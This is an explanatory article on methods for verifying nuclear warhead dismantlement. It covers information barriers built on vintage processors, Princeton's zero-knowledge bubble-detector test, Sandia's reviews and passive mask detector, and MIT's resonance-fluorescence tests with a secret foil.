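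Building the system from modules makes the technique more practical. Inspectors can take home a sample of modules instead of a whole machine, and spare modules cost less than spare systems. The Los Alamos team describes a neutron detector made of six separate slabs, any of which inspectors could choose. They consider size more important than complexity, since inspectors with enough time can work out how a complicated but portable module works. But very small modules are easier to lose track of.

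Random selection therefore gives much more assurance than inspecting a finished box at the host's site, but it depends on continuous custody of the units and on how well inspectors can examine modern electronics. Delegates from the United States and 12 states without nuclear weapons discussed such problems in London in December 2011. The UK-Norway Initiative reported wide agreement that "jointly trustable systems" still required major technological development.

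### Princeton's Information Barrier Experimental

In 2015, researchers at Princeton built the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX) to make the electronics easier to examine. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, describes it as a cheap platform on which other researchers could compare methods and look for weaknesses. The parts cost about $700. The most expensive was the Red Pitaya, a small commercial circuit board with a computer and electronics for digitising signals very quickly.

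The IBX applies a template test. It compares an inspected item's gamma-ray spectrum with up to three stored templates, which are the spectra of reference items, and lights show which template the item matches or that it matches none. Its sodium-iodide detector measures gamma-ray energies much less precisely than a germanium detector but does not need extreme cooling.

To compare two spectra, the software calculates the fraction of gamma rays below each energy in each spectrum, then finds the largest difference between the two sets of fractions. Identical spectra would give zero, and the researchers set the limit at 0.010. The version they used needs only about five lines of code, which an inspector could easily check by hand.

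They tested it with a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item. For the false item, they placed a weak caesium-137 source beside the cobalt, which raised the total count rate by about 7 per cent. Over 50 one-minute measurements of each, the average difference was 0.004 for the genuine item and 0.016 for the false one, and they judged that the limit separated the two reliably. But 50 trials are too few to establish a very low error rate. Even if all 50 results for the genuine item were correct, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

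The test also used the same cobalt source throughout, so it did not show how well the limit would work given the slight differences between warheads of one type.

Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser did not intend the IBX for real inspections. The software is open, but the circuit board and the module that powers the detector are not. The analysis runs under Linux, a large general-purpose operating system, on a modern processor. To help researchers find errors, the prototype also saves a record of every gamma ray it detects, which a real information barrier must never do.

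### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser next looked for a processor so simple and old that neither side would have much reason to suspect it. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), they argued that no one had demonstrated a viable information barrier in thirty years of work. By their standard, the host must accept measurements of secret objects and the inspector must have high confidence in the results. The Los Alamos demonstration of 2000 had met only the first condition.

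Their second prototype, IBX II, runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, which leaves very little room for a hidden program. The chip's designers also could not have planned to defeat an inspection instrument that nobody had yet specified. Hobbyists have since photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors, so both sides could compare a chip with a public description.

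Kütt and Glaser added two circuit boards of their own, one to power a sodium-iodide detector and one to digitise its signals, and published the designs. The Apple does all the analysis with a program of about 4,000 bytes. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate Kütt and Glaser expect one metre from a warhead. It sorts them into 256 energy channels, which it then merges into 12 broad bins.

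The program compares the item with the template using a chi-squared test, a standard measure of how far two sets of counts differ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays from the inspected item in bin i, Tᵢ is the number in the same bin of the template, and Σ adds the results for all 12 bins. If a bin contains 20,000 counts for the template and 21,000 for the item, it adds 1,000² / 20,000, or 50, to the total. Random variation alone adds about 1 per bin, so a perfect match would usually score around 12. Kütt and Glaser chose a pass limit of 100 for their demonstration and left the actual limit for negotiators to set.

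The researchers measured a genuine and a false item 150 times each, again using cobalt with and without a little caesium, and the two items' scores were clearly separate. The old computer also recorded essentially the same spectrum as a modern commercial detector system. A 1970s processor is therefore powerful enough for the task, since the quality of the measurement depends mainly on the crystal. As with the first IBX, they used small laboratory sources and did not test warhead materials.

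The argument from age applies to the design of the 6502, but inspectors would also need to know that a particular chip follows that design. A manufacturer still makes the 6502, so inspectors cannot assume that a given chip is old. Kütt and Glaser proposed checking chips with high-resolution X-ray microscopy, dating their materials, tracing their history or testing their logic, and noted that one working method would be enough. In 2019 they still planned to investigate such checks. The argument also does not cover the new circuit boards. The board that powers the detector includes a modern commercial module, chosen mainly for safety, which the researchers thought they could replace with simple parts.

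If the checks work, inspectors might be able to bring the unit themselves, an option Kütt and Glaser call "bring your own information barrier". The host would then have to confirm that the unit was safe, which should be easier with a few thousand transistors than with billions. The host could also keep the unit after the measurement, which would cost the inspectors little because old computers are cheap.

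A simple processor would still have to handle a secret spectrum, and a template test also requires someone to store the secret template between inspections. Kütt and Glaser were considering storing it on punched cards. The holes would make the storage easy to examine, but anyone who could read the cards would have the secret. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues acknowledged that strong information barriers were possible and cited the UK–Norway instrument as an example. But they doubted that any electronic barrier would convince a truly sceptical host and inspector, and were working on a test that would never record the secret.

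## Princeton's zero-knowledge neutron test

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton University and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, wanted a test that would produce no secret measurements to hide. They outlined one in 2012 and published it in Nature in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. The test passes neutrons through a warhead and a reference item and shows whether the two match, without giving the inspector an image of either.

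### Proving a claim and nothing else

An ordinary proof usually shows why a statement is true. To prove that 91 is not a prime number, Alice can write 91 = 7 × 13, but then Bob also knows the factors. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the other side that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Fisch, Freund and Naor explain in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (2014) that any statement with an efficient proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse.

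These proofs rely on questions and chance. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, mostly at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, illustrate this with square roots in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015). A miniature version uses remainders after division by 77. Alice claims to know a number whose square leaves the remainder 15. Her number is 13, since 169 is 2 × 77 + 15. She picks a random number, 10, and sends Bob the remainders of 10², which is 23, and of 15 × 23, which is 37. Bob may ask for the square root of either one. For 23 she answers 10, and for 37 she answers 53, the remainder of 13 × 10.

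Bob could work out 13 if he had both answers, but he gets only one, and by itself it is a random number. If Alice did not know 13, she could prepare an answer to one question but not to both, so Bob would have an even chance of catching her in each round. (With a number as small as 77 he could find 13 by trial and error, so real proofs use enormous numbers.)

Bob learns nothing about the secret because he could have written the whole exchange himself. He could pick 53, square it to get 37, and work backwards to 23. Cryptographers call a protocol zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything he sees without the prover.

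Digital proofs of this kind could be used in arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking declared warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data. But a proof about records cannot show that the object in a container is a warhead, so Glaser, Barak and Goldston needed a proof about the object itself.

The Princeton marble game shows how a zero-knowledge test could work. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes the 2014 version. Alice has two cups that she says hold the same secret number of marbles, N, and two buckets that she says already hold 100 − N each. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket. If she is honest, he counts 100 marbles in each bucket, whatever N is. In the version with ten pairs of buckets, Bob could inspect nine pairs because they had nothing to do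 with Alice's secret.

If the cups hold 30 and 40 marbles, Alice can prepare buckets of 70 and 60 and hope that Bob pairs them as she planned. Half the time he will pair them the other way and count 90 and 110. Choosing the pairing is Bob's only protection. He cannot look into the buckets beforehand, because a bucket with 70 marbles would tell him that the cup holds 30.

### A negative made of bubbles

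Neutrons can make a shadow picture of an object, as X-rays do. Glaser, Barak and Goldston chose 14-million-electronvolt (14 MeV) neutrons, which penetrate dense objects well. An inch of steel weakens such a beam by 44 per cent and an inch of aluminium by 27 per cent, so detectors behind a warhead would record its internal structure. This picture would be highly classified.

In 2012, Glaser and colleagues imagined an electronic detector that would start from a random number and keep only part of its count, so that the final reading would look random. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013) proposed using bubble detectors, which need no electronics. A bubble detector is a tube of gel containing droplets of liquid ready to boil. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the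 gel, so bubbles accumulate over successive exposures. Pressurizing the gel turns the bubbles back into droplets.

The two sides first agree on a total count, N_max, such as the number of bubbles a detector would collect in the agreed time with nothing in the beam. Suppose N_max is 1,000 and a detector behind one part of the warhead would collect 400 bubbles. The host secretly exposes that detector to neutrons beforehand until it holds about 600. The host preloads every detector this way, so after the inspection each holds about 1,000, however much metal stood in front of it. The preloaded bubbles form a negative of the warhead image that the inspection adds.

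Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure in detail. Its main steps are:

1. In private, the host prepares negatives for each angle and neutron energy the inspector may ask for.
2. The inspector names an angle and an energy, and the host brings out one set of preloaded detectors for each item, including the reference item. Opaque covers hide the bubbles.
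3. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which item.
4. The host exposes the items to the neutrons, and each side measures the output of the source with its own monitor.
5. Both sides count the bubbles and use an agreed statistical test to check that the totals are consistent with N_max.
6. The inspector selects some detectors, and the two sides clear the bubbles and expose the tubes again to check that they work.

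A host that presents a hoax needs a negative that matches it, but does not know which item the inspector will use that negative on.

The procedure is a template test, so it can detect missing material even in an object that still meets every agreed attribute. In their 2012 simulations, Glaser and colleagues removed 800 grams of plutonium from a model weapon core, and the comparison showed the change. In most template tests, the two sides have to guard a stored record of the reference item. Here the reference item is among the objects under test, so the inspector needs no record of it, though he or she still has to trust the item itself.

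### Why a genuine item reveals nothing

When particles arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number a detector counts follows a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so a count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about √1,000, or 32.

The preload and the inspection each produce such a count. If the preload averages a bubbles and the item adds b on average, the chance that the detector ends with k bubbles is

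P(k) = Σⱼ [e⁻ᵃ aʲ / j!] × [e⁻ᵇ bᵏ⁻ʲ / (k − j)!] = e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ (a + b)ᵏ / k!

where the sum covers every way of dividing the k bubbles between preload and inspection. On the right-hand side, a and b appear only as a sum, which is N_max. A detector that held 600 bubbles and gained 400 therefore has exactly the same range of outcomes as one that held 100 and gained 900. The inspector already knew N_max and could have simulated the results at home by drawing random numbers that average 1,000.

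The preload has to vary at random too. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in a detector, only the 400 added by the item would vary, and the total would typically differ from 1,000 by 20 instead of 32. After enough measurements, an inspector could work out from the smaller spread that the item had added 400. If the host makes the preload by exposing the detector to neutrons, the preload has the right variation.

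Warheads of the same type also differ slightly. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser therefore distinguish two standards. Under perfect zero knowledge, any two genuine items give results with exactly the same distribution. Under statistical zero knowledge, the distributions may differ, but too little for anyone to tell them apart.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser also point out that an information barrier that both sides could trust would itself be a zero-knowledge proof, since it shows only a green or red light. The bubble test uses simple equipment, while a barrier is a complicated machine, but the test may output hundreds of numbers, and the host has to be sure that none of them reveals a secret.

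Fisch and colleagues, who gave the first formal treatment of such proofs, separated the logic of a test from its physical operations. Mathematicians can prove that the logic is sound, so any remaining doubt is about the physical assumptions. With this approach, they found that even the marble game with random buckets leaks a little information. If Alice's random number is very small, Bob might count only three marbles and learn that her bag held no more than three. They prevented this by having Alice prepare extra buckets and use whichever pair brings the total into a fixed range in which every number is equally likely.

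The neutron test assumes, among other things, that nobody can tell pre-loaded bubbles from fresh ones. Glaser raised this issue in 2014, asking, "Can we distinguish a fresh bubble from a pre-loaded bubble?" The inspector also must not measure the slight radioactivity that neutrons leave in the detectors, because it might reveal how long the host had exposed each detector. Philippe and colleagues therefore assume that the inspector acts in full view of the host and can use only the agreed counting method.

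### The odds for a cheating host

The chance that a cheating host escapes detection depends on three quantities:

- n is the number of items in the test, including the reference item
- s is the number of hoaxes among them
- β is the highest chance that an item passes when its negative does not match it

The host does best to prepare s negatives that match the hoaxes and n − s that match the genuine items. The inspector's random choice can send the s hoax negatives to any s of the n items, and the number of ways to do this is C(n,s) = n! / (s! (n − s)!). Only one of them puts every hoax negative on a hoax, so that happens with a chance of 1/C(n,s). In all other cases at least one item meets the wrong negative, and the host escapes with a chance of at most β. The total chance of escape is therefore at most

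p = 1/C(n,s) + (1 − 1/C(n,s)) β

If the host prepared any other number of hoax negatives, at least one item would always be paired with the wrong negative, so the host's chance of escaping detection would be at most β.

With ten items, one hoax and β = 0.1, C(10,1) is 10 and p is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Philippe and colleagues thought this might be enough to deter a host. With only a reference item and one other, p is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so a cheating host would escape detection more often than not. Over five independent rounds, each with new negatives and a new random choice, that chance falls to 0.55⁵, or about 0.05. This agrees with the 95 per cent confidence after five rounds that Glaser and Goldston (2015) gave in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a talk at Los Alamos.

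Changing the number of hoaxes among ten items gives a less obvious result.

| Hoaxes among ten items | C(10,s) | Highest chance of escape in one round (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.19 |

A host that keeps nine real warheads and presents nine identical hoaxes is no more likely to be caught in one round than a host that does this with one. With nine hoaxes, the genuine reference item is the only one that differs, so the host again needs one particular negative to be paired with one particular item. A larger group makes detection more likely in both cases. Philippe, Barak and Glaser calculate that a host with one hoax among 25 items, tested with a reference item, would have a 96 per cent chance of being caught if the test never missed a mismatch.

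If the test often misses mismatches, more rounds may not help. Suppose that it misses 90 per cent of them (β = 0.9) and there are only two items. A cheating host could then pass a round up to 95 per cent of the time. If random variation makes genuine items fail 5 per cent of the time, an honest host also passes 95 per cent of the time, and the inspector could not tell the two apart however many rounds they played.

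### The 2016 experiment with metal cubes

Glaser and colleagues first used computer simulations to find out how well the test reveals mismatches. They modelled the British Test Object, a ball about 19 centimetres across with rings of tungsten and other materials, which weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. When they replaced the tungsten with lead, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to reduce the chance of missing the change to below 1 per cent, with a threshold that also failed 5 per cent of genuine items. They proposed retesting every failed item to clear the false alarms.

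Philippe and colleagues then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of a warhead they used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood. A generator sent 14 MeV neutrons through the cubes to a row of seven bubble detectors. Each exposure took about four minutes and aimed for only about 120 bubbles, because too many bubbles would hide one another in photographs. The researchers repeated each test ten times and added up the counts, which gave an N_max of 1,191.

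They scored each object by the difference between the count in each detector, N, and the target:

T = Σ (N − N_max)² / (2N_max + N_ref)

N_ref is the number of bubbles that the reference item alone would produce at that position, and Σ adds the results for the seven detectors. Random variation adds about 1 per detector, so a genuine item should score around 7.

| Object under the hood | Score (T) | Chance that a genuine item would score at least as high |
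|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference item | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | 453 | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% (p = 0.013) |

The last object is the most informative because its result depends on where the two sides set the limit. It would fail if they rejected anything with a probability below 5 per cent, but pass if the limit were 1 per cent. Philippe and colleagues recommended a tighter criterion or repeated testing for a change this small. More bubbles would also help, because the difference between two objects grows in proportion to the bubble count, while the random variation grows only as the square root of the count. With four times as many bubbles, the last object's expected score would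 rise to about 50.

The predicted typical error in the experiment was about 54 bubbles per detector, compared with about 35 in an ideal test, where the only error would come from random variation in the preload and the inspection. The additional error came from calibrating the detectors and from the host's measurement of the reference item. An error in that measurement would affect every negative the host made from it, so an inspector who saw many results might eventually learn something from the error. The host can reduce this error by taking more images beforehand.

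The experiment checked all five objects against negatives made for the reference item, so it tested the detection of mismatches but not the inspector's random choice. It also used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It is good evidence that the preloading works, but β for a realistic warhead hoax remains unknown.

### Same shape, different material

Images made with 14 MeV neutrons are poor at distinguishing isotopes. Glaser and colleagues acknowledged that uranium-235, which can fuel a weapon, and the far more common uranium-238 undergo fission at similar rates when hit by neutrons of this energy. An object with the right shape but the wrong isotope might therefore look much like the real one.

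The Princeton researchers proposed testing the item with neutrons of more than one energy. Neutrons of about 300,000 electronvolts are too slow to form bubbles in a detector with a threshold of 500,000, but they can split atoms in the weapon material. Fission releases faster neutrons, which do form bubbles, so the bubble count depends mainly on how readily the material undergoes fission. In simulations that Glaser and Goldston presented in 2015, this method distinguished a sphere of weapons-grade plutonium, with 93.7 per cent plutonium-239, from one with 81.2 per cent.

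The same simulation shows how much secrecy reduces accuracy. The sphere alone would have produced about 1,540 bubbles, with a typical random variation of 39. Glaser and Goldston set N_max at 10,000 to hide that number, which increased the variation to 100, so the two sides would have to measure for longer to detect the same difference. Researchers at MIT have tested for isotopes more directly, using neutrons at energies that particular isotopes absorb. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) is their most recent work on this approach.

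### When a mismatch gives the secret away

The zero-knowledge guarantee holds only if the host follows the procedure. If a hoax is measured against a negative that doesn't match it, the counts form a pattern of highs and lows, like the 90 and 110 from the mismatched cups and buckets. Bob can tell from those totals that the cups differ by ten marbles, and an inspector might similarly learn something about the real warhead from the pattern.

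Princeton's researchers consider it an advantage that cheating could expose classified information, because it gives the host another reason not to cheat. John Finney of University College London, who was not part of the project, also liked this idea. But a leak could harm others besides the cheater, because an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons could receive the kind of design information that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep from spreading.

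Honest mistakes could also leak information. If an item stood slightly out of place, the counts would be too high on one side of each internal edge and too low on the other, tracing the item's outline. If the neutron source failed completely, the detectors would show the negative itself. Marleau and colleagues also worried about errors too small to notice in one inspection. For example, an error of 5 bubbles in 1,000 would be hidden by the usual variation of 32 in a single measurement, but it would stand out after 400 measurements, when the average would vary by only 1.6.

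One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone reads their counts. The inspector can still see whether the counts vary too much, but cannot tell which part of the warhead each count came from. Marleau and colleagues thought this might solve most of the problem, but were not sure the variation itself would be harmless. They also suggested that the host keep the detectors and the results, so that inspectors could not combine small errors over time.

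Glaser and Goldston proposed letting the host check the result first. The two sides would photograph the detectors without developing the film, and the host would then examine the detectors alone. If it found no pattern, it would release them. The inspector would then compare the detectors with the developed photographs to confirm that nobody had changed them.

A cheating host would refuse to release a bad result, so the parties would have to count repeated refusals as a failure. An honest host could then recover from an accident by repeating the measurement, but a cheating host could also hide the pattern and would no longer risk exposing a secret. The parties therefore have to choose between protecting the host from accidents and using the risk of a leak as a deterrent.

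### Sandia's tabletop exercise

On 3 September 2014, specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia to examine the design published in Nature that summer. One of them, Duncan MacArthur of Los Alamos, had already taken part in an exercise where the designers invited others to look for weaknesses. Marleau and colleagues concluded in their report that the test was not quite a zero-knowledge protocol in the sense cryptographers use, but that parts of it were valuable.

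The panel's main objection was that the test shows only that the items match. If the host presented only empty containers, they would all match. The inspector therefore needs a reference item known to be genuine, and the panel saw no way to avoid this requirement. Glaser and colleagues had suggested choosing one at random from weapons in service, which makes a hoax harder but does not rule it out.

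Repetition also takes longer than it does in cryptography. A computer can run the square-root exchange in seconds, but the panel estimated that one warhead measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and thought more than a few tens of measurements per item unlikely. Repetition also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a genuine item fails 5 per cent of the time, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least once in 20 measurements. The panel expected that neither government would want to explain such a failure. Testing many items together, as in the example with 25, reduces the number of rounds the inspector needs, and the panel recommended research on this.

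The panel also thought that inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a false item before they trusted it, but a rejection would probably reveal part of the negative. The panel suggested letting inspectors bring an object that ought to fail, but did not say how the host could safely show them the result. Philippe and colleagues later proposed clearing some of the detectors and exposing them again. This avoids the risk and shows that the detectors work, but it does not show that the complete test would catch a hoax.

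Politics can also complicate the Alice and Bob model. A host might fail a test on purpose, as a threat or to keep others guessing. Governments also want to convince third parties, but a zero-knowledge proof convinces only Bob, the verifier, because he could have made up his record of the exchange. Similarly, a third country would have to trust that the host and inspector had not staged the test together.

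The panel most valued letting inspectors choose at the last minute which detectors go with which items. In most designs the host controls the whole measurement, so the inspector has little reason to trust it. In the Princeton test, the inspector's choice provides evidence even if the host owns all the equipment. The panel noted that the same choice could strengthen a test with any kind of detector, so it could be useful even if no one adopts the bubble test.

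### Sandia's own detector

In *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2017), Marleau and Krentz-Wee objected that once the host has prepared a system like Princeton's, the inspector can no longer examine it freely because it holds sensitive information. Preloaded detectors cause this problem before the measurement, whereas an information barrier causes it only afterward. Sandia's researchers later designed an instrument that contains no secret information.

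The Sandia design places two items on opposite sides of a single detector, which is surrounded by a rotating mask. Wherever one half of the mask has an opening, the other half is solid at the matching place. If the mask lets through radiation from the left side of one item, it blocks the left side of the other and lets through the right. If the left side of each item contributes 200 counts and the right side 300, the detector counts 500 at every position of the mask. If the items differ, the count rises and falls as the mask turns. The instrument uses radiation the items emit, so it needs no neutron beam.

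Inspectors could examine the equipment before, during and after the measurement because a match produces only a steady count. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) tested a version that detects neutrons and one that detects gamma rays. They used small sources moving in circles to imitate rings of radioactive material, and the results agreed with their predictions for matching and mismatched pairs. In their proposed procedure, a simple counter shows inspectors only whether the count is too low or too high, so even a mismatch would reveal little.

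In August 2025 the team took both instruments to the Pantex warhead plant. Marleau's *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (2025), named after the gamma-ray instrument, describes measurements of two assemblies that resembled nuclear explosives but had no high explosives or electrical parts. He reports that the instruments could show both a match and a mismatch. If the team could not obtain two identical objects, the plan allowed it to measure one object twice for the matching case. That would show how the instrument responds to a perfect copy, but not how it responds to the small differences between real warheads.

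The design still needs a trusted item for comparison, and its gamma-ray version detects uranium-235 only indirectly, through other uranium isotopes. It can also leak a little information, because the count fluctuates slightly, even for identical items, as the edge of an opening passes a large detector. Marleau warns that someone who saved the data from many measurements might learn something about the item's design from those fluctuations.

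## MIT's physically encrypted isotope tests

Princeton's original test is poor at telling isotopes apart. A host could exploit this by keeping its weapons plutonium, which is about 93 per cent plutonium-239, and submitting reactor plutonium in the same shape. Reactor plutonium contains much less of that isotope and is easier to obtain. Since 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have developed tests that use reactions specific to each isotope. These tests protect the host's secrets by physical encryption, in which the host places material of secret composition in the beam to mask the measurement before the detector records it.

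### Nuclear resonance fluorescence

An atomic nucleus can hold only certain amounts of energy. It can absorb a photon, a particle of light or X-rays, that carries almost exactly enough energy to lift it to a higher level. The nucleus soon drops back and emits a new photon of the same energy or a little less. Physicists call this nuclear resonance fluorescence. Each isotope absorbs and emits photons at its own energies, called lines, and these show which isotopes a material contains. Uranium-235 has a strong line at 1.733 million electronvolts (MeV), while uranium-238 has lines at 2.176, 2.209 and 2.245 MeV. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, Danagoulian compares the method with optical spectroscopy, which identifies a substance by the colours it absorbs.

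### The secret foil

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, proposed a template test that uses this effect. A measurement has four steps:

1. An electron beam strikes a metal target, which gives off photons of every energy up to a maximum.
2. The photons pass through the inspected object. Each isotope in it removes photons at its own energies and leaves narrow gaps in the beam.
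3. The remaining photons strike a foil that contains the same isotopes, in amounts only the host knows. Nuclei in the foil absorb photons at those energies and re-emit them in all directions.
4. Detectors to one side count the photons from the foil. Thick lead stops them from seeing the object itself.

The more uranium-238 the object contains, the fewer photons of the right energy reach the foil, and the weaker the foil's signal at the uranium-238 lines. The foil also makes the gaps measurable, because its nuclei respond only to photons at the energies where the gaps lie. A germanium detector could not measure a gap directly, since a gap is only about 1 electronvolt wide and even a good detector blurs energies by about 1,000 electronvolts.

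For a simple slab containing one isotope, Vavrek and colleagues give the number of photons that get through as

φ_t(E) = φ_0(E) × exp[−D (μ_nr(E) + μ_NRF(E))]

- φ_0(E) is the number of photons of energy E that enter the slab
- φ_t(E) is the number that come out on the far side
- D is the thickness of the slab
- μ_NRF(E) is how strongly the isotope absorbs photons by resonance, which is large only at its own energies
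- μ_nr(E) is how strongly it absorbs or scatters photons in all other ways, which changes only slowly with energy

The formula assumes that every photon that interacts leaves the beam. In a thick object, some photons lose a little energy by scattering and partly refill the gaps, so the formula needs a correction of about 5 per cent at 90 grams of material per square centimetre.

The foil's signal depends on both φ_t and the foil's thickness. If a foil would produce 1,000 counts at one uranium line with nothing in the beam, and the uranium in the reference item removes 40 per cent of the photons at that energy, the detectors record 600 counts, ignoring ordinary absorption. They would also record 600 with a foil that could produce only 750 counts and an object that removed 20 per cent of the photons. An inspector who doesn't know the foil's thickness cannot tell these cases apart. But if the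 host then submits an object with lead in place of the uranium, the count with the first foil rises to 1,000, and the difference from the reference item's 600 exposes the hoax.

The host and the inspectors could keep the foil in joint custody so that nobody changes it between the two measurements. Inspectors can tell from the lines in the spectrum that the foil contains the agreed isotopes. In Danagoulian's scheme the inspectors supply the detectors and electronics and the host checks them, whereas with most information barriers the inspectors have to trust equipment that the host holds. The host can accept this because the detectors never receive an unmasked signal, provided the lead works. Danagoulian told MIT's news service, "You can't hack the laws of nature", but the detectors are still electronic, and the host still has to check that they are not measuring anything else.

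### One reading from each angle

Kemp and colleagues also wanted to check the object's shape without making an image. Their detector gives one total for the whole beam, a single-pixel measurement. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, write the total seen from a source at position r as

K f(r) = ∫ exp[−P f(r, θ)] dθ

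Here f is the density at each point of the object, and P f(r, θ) is the density summed along the line from r in direction θ. The integral adds up what gets through in every direction.

An object that transmits half the photons everywhere gives the same total as one that transmits 90 per cent on one side and 10 per cent on the other. If both are made of the same material, the uneven object contains about 1.7 times as much of it, so a single total does not reveal the mass. For the same reason, a false object could match the reference item from one direction. The inspectors therefore compare the two objects from several randomly chosen angles, and the host has to prepare the object before it knows the angles.

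Murphy's *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* (2016), an MIT news article, reports that the team simulated a Soviet warhead from the 1989 Black Sea experiment. In the simulation, a pair of 21-second measurements detected a set of standard hoaxes with a probability above 99.9 per cent. Danagoulian's slides give the size of two of the differences. Replacing the weapons plutonium with uranium-238 changed the strongest line by 107 standard deviations, and replacing it with fuel-grade plutonium, which is closer to the real thing, changed it by 14.6. (A standard deviation is the typical size of random variation in a measurement.)

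Kemp told Murphy that the team had mathematically defined every object that could pass, then designed the procedure so that any fake that could still pass would be harder to make than a real warhead. This does not rule out every hoax, but it may be enough, because a host gains little from a fake that costs more than the weapon it saves. The argument depends on how many angles the inspectors use.

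### The 2018 experiment

Vavrek and colleagues tested the measurement at MIT with an electron accelerator and three germanium detectors. They had no warhead, so they used plates of depleted uranium, which is almost all uranium-238, between two layers of plastic that represented the explosive. For the hoaxes, they replaced the uranium with lead and matched its weight per square centimetre to within 1 per cent. Their foil contained depleted uranium and aluminium.

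For each object they added up the signal in six uranium lines to get a total, T, and compared the candidate with the reference item:

ν = (T_cand − T_temp) / √(δT_cand² + δT_temp²)

T_cand and T_temp are the totals for the candidate and the reference item, and δT is the uncertainty in each. The result, ν, is the difference between the totals, measured in standard deviations. A large positive value suggests that uranium is missing.

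| Object | Difference from the reference item (ν) |
|---|---|
| Genuine item, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced with lead | 7.9 |
| The same hoax, measured again | 9.8 |
| Thicker item, all uranium replaced with lead | 10.7 |
| Thicker item, half the uranium replaced with lead | 4.6 |

With the alarm threshold set at 3, the test rejected every hoax and passed the genuine item. An honest item would exceed 3 by chance about once in 370 tests. The researchers suggested a threshold of 5 for parties that mainly want to avoid false alarms, since an honest item would exceed it only about six times in ten million. The half-substituted item would have passed at that threshold, but a longer measurement would separate it more clearly.

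The result for the genuine item is harder to interpret than the hoax results. The researchers attributed the difference of 1.7 mainly to day-to-day changes in the beam, which a longer measurement would not remove. They also had only one such comparison, far too few to estimate how often genuine warheads would fail the test. A modern accelerator should be steadier than theirs, which needed about half an hour of conditioning for every four hours of use.

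The spectra of genuine and false objects were much alike away from the uranium lines, and the researchers concluded that an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed these hoaxes. This supports the case for testing isotopes, but the experiment did not test the rest of the proposal. The researchers viewed each object from one direction, did not try a false shape, and used no uranium-235 or plutonium.

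### How long a real warhead would take

The stand-ins were also thin, with 11 to 17 grams of material per square centimetre in the path of the beam, compared with about 50 to 200 in published warhead models. The strongest lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than the uranium-238 lines in the experiment. Vavrek and colleagues estimated the effort for realistic models by multiplying beam current, time and number of detectors. The experiment used about 60 detector-microampere-hours per object. A thick model with weapons uranium and depleted uranium would need 40,000, and the worst case, with plutonium and depleted uranium, 800,000.

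Better equipment would make up most of the difference. A commercial accelerator can supply 5,000 microamperes, 200 times the current in the experiment, and the researchers proposed 30 detectors instead of three. The uranium model would then take 40,000 / (30 × 5,000) hours, or about 16 minutes. Their estimate was 15 to 20 minutes per view of each object for the uranium model and about five hours for the plutonium model. Comparing one candidate with the reference item from three angles takes six measurements, or about 30 hours for the plutonium model. The researchers estimated that the equipment would cost about $5 million.

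These estimates assume that the calculated number of photons is right. In preliminary runs, the researchers detected 1.5 to 2 times fewer than they expected, probably because of problems with the beam. More current would send about 30 times as many photons into each detector, which could overload it. The host may also worry about the radiation dose to the warhead. It was roughly 30 gray an hour for the thinner stand-in. Using more detectors reduces the dose needed for the same confidence.

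### Why the researchers do not call it zero-knowledge

The inspector receives the masked spectra as well as a verdict, and may be able to use them to calculate the thicknesses of the object and the foil. Each line in a spectrum gives an equation that links the two thicknesses. The isotope absorbs more strongly at some lines than at others, so the equations differ. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that, with simplifying assumptions, an inspector might have as many equations as unknowns and be able to solve them.

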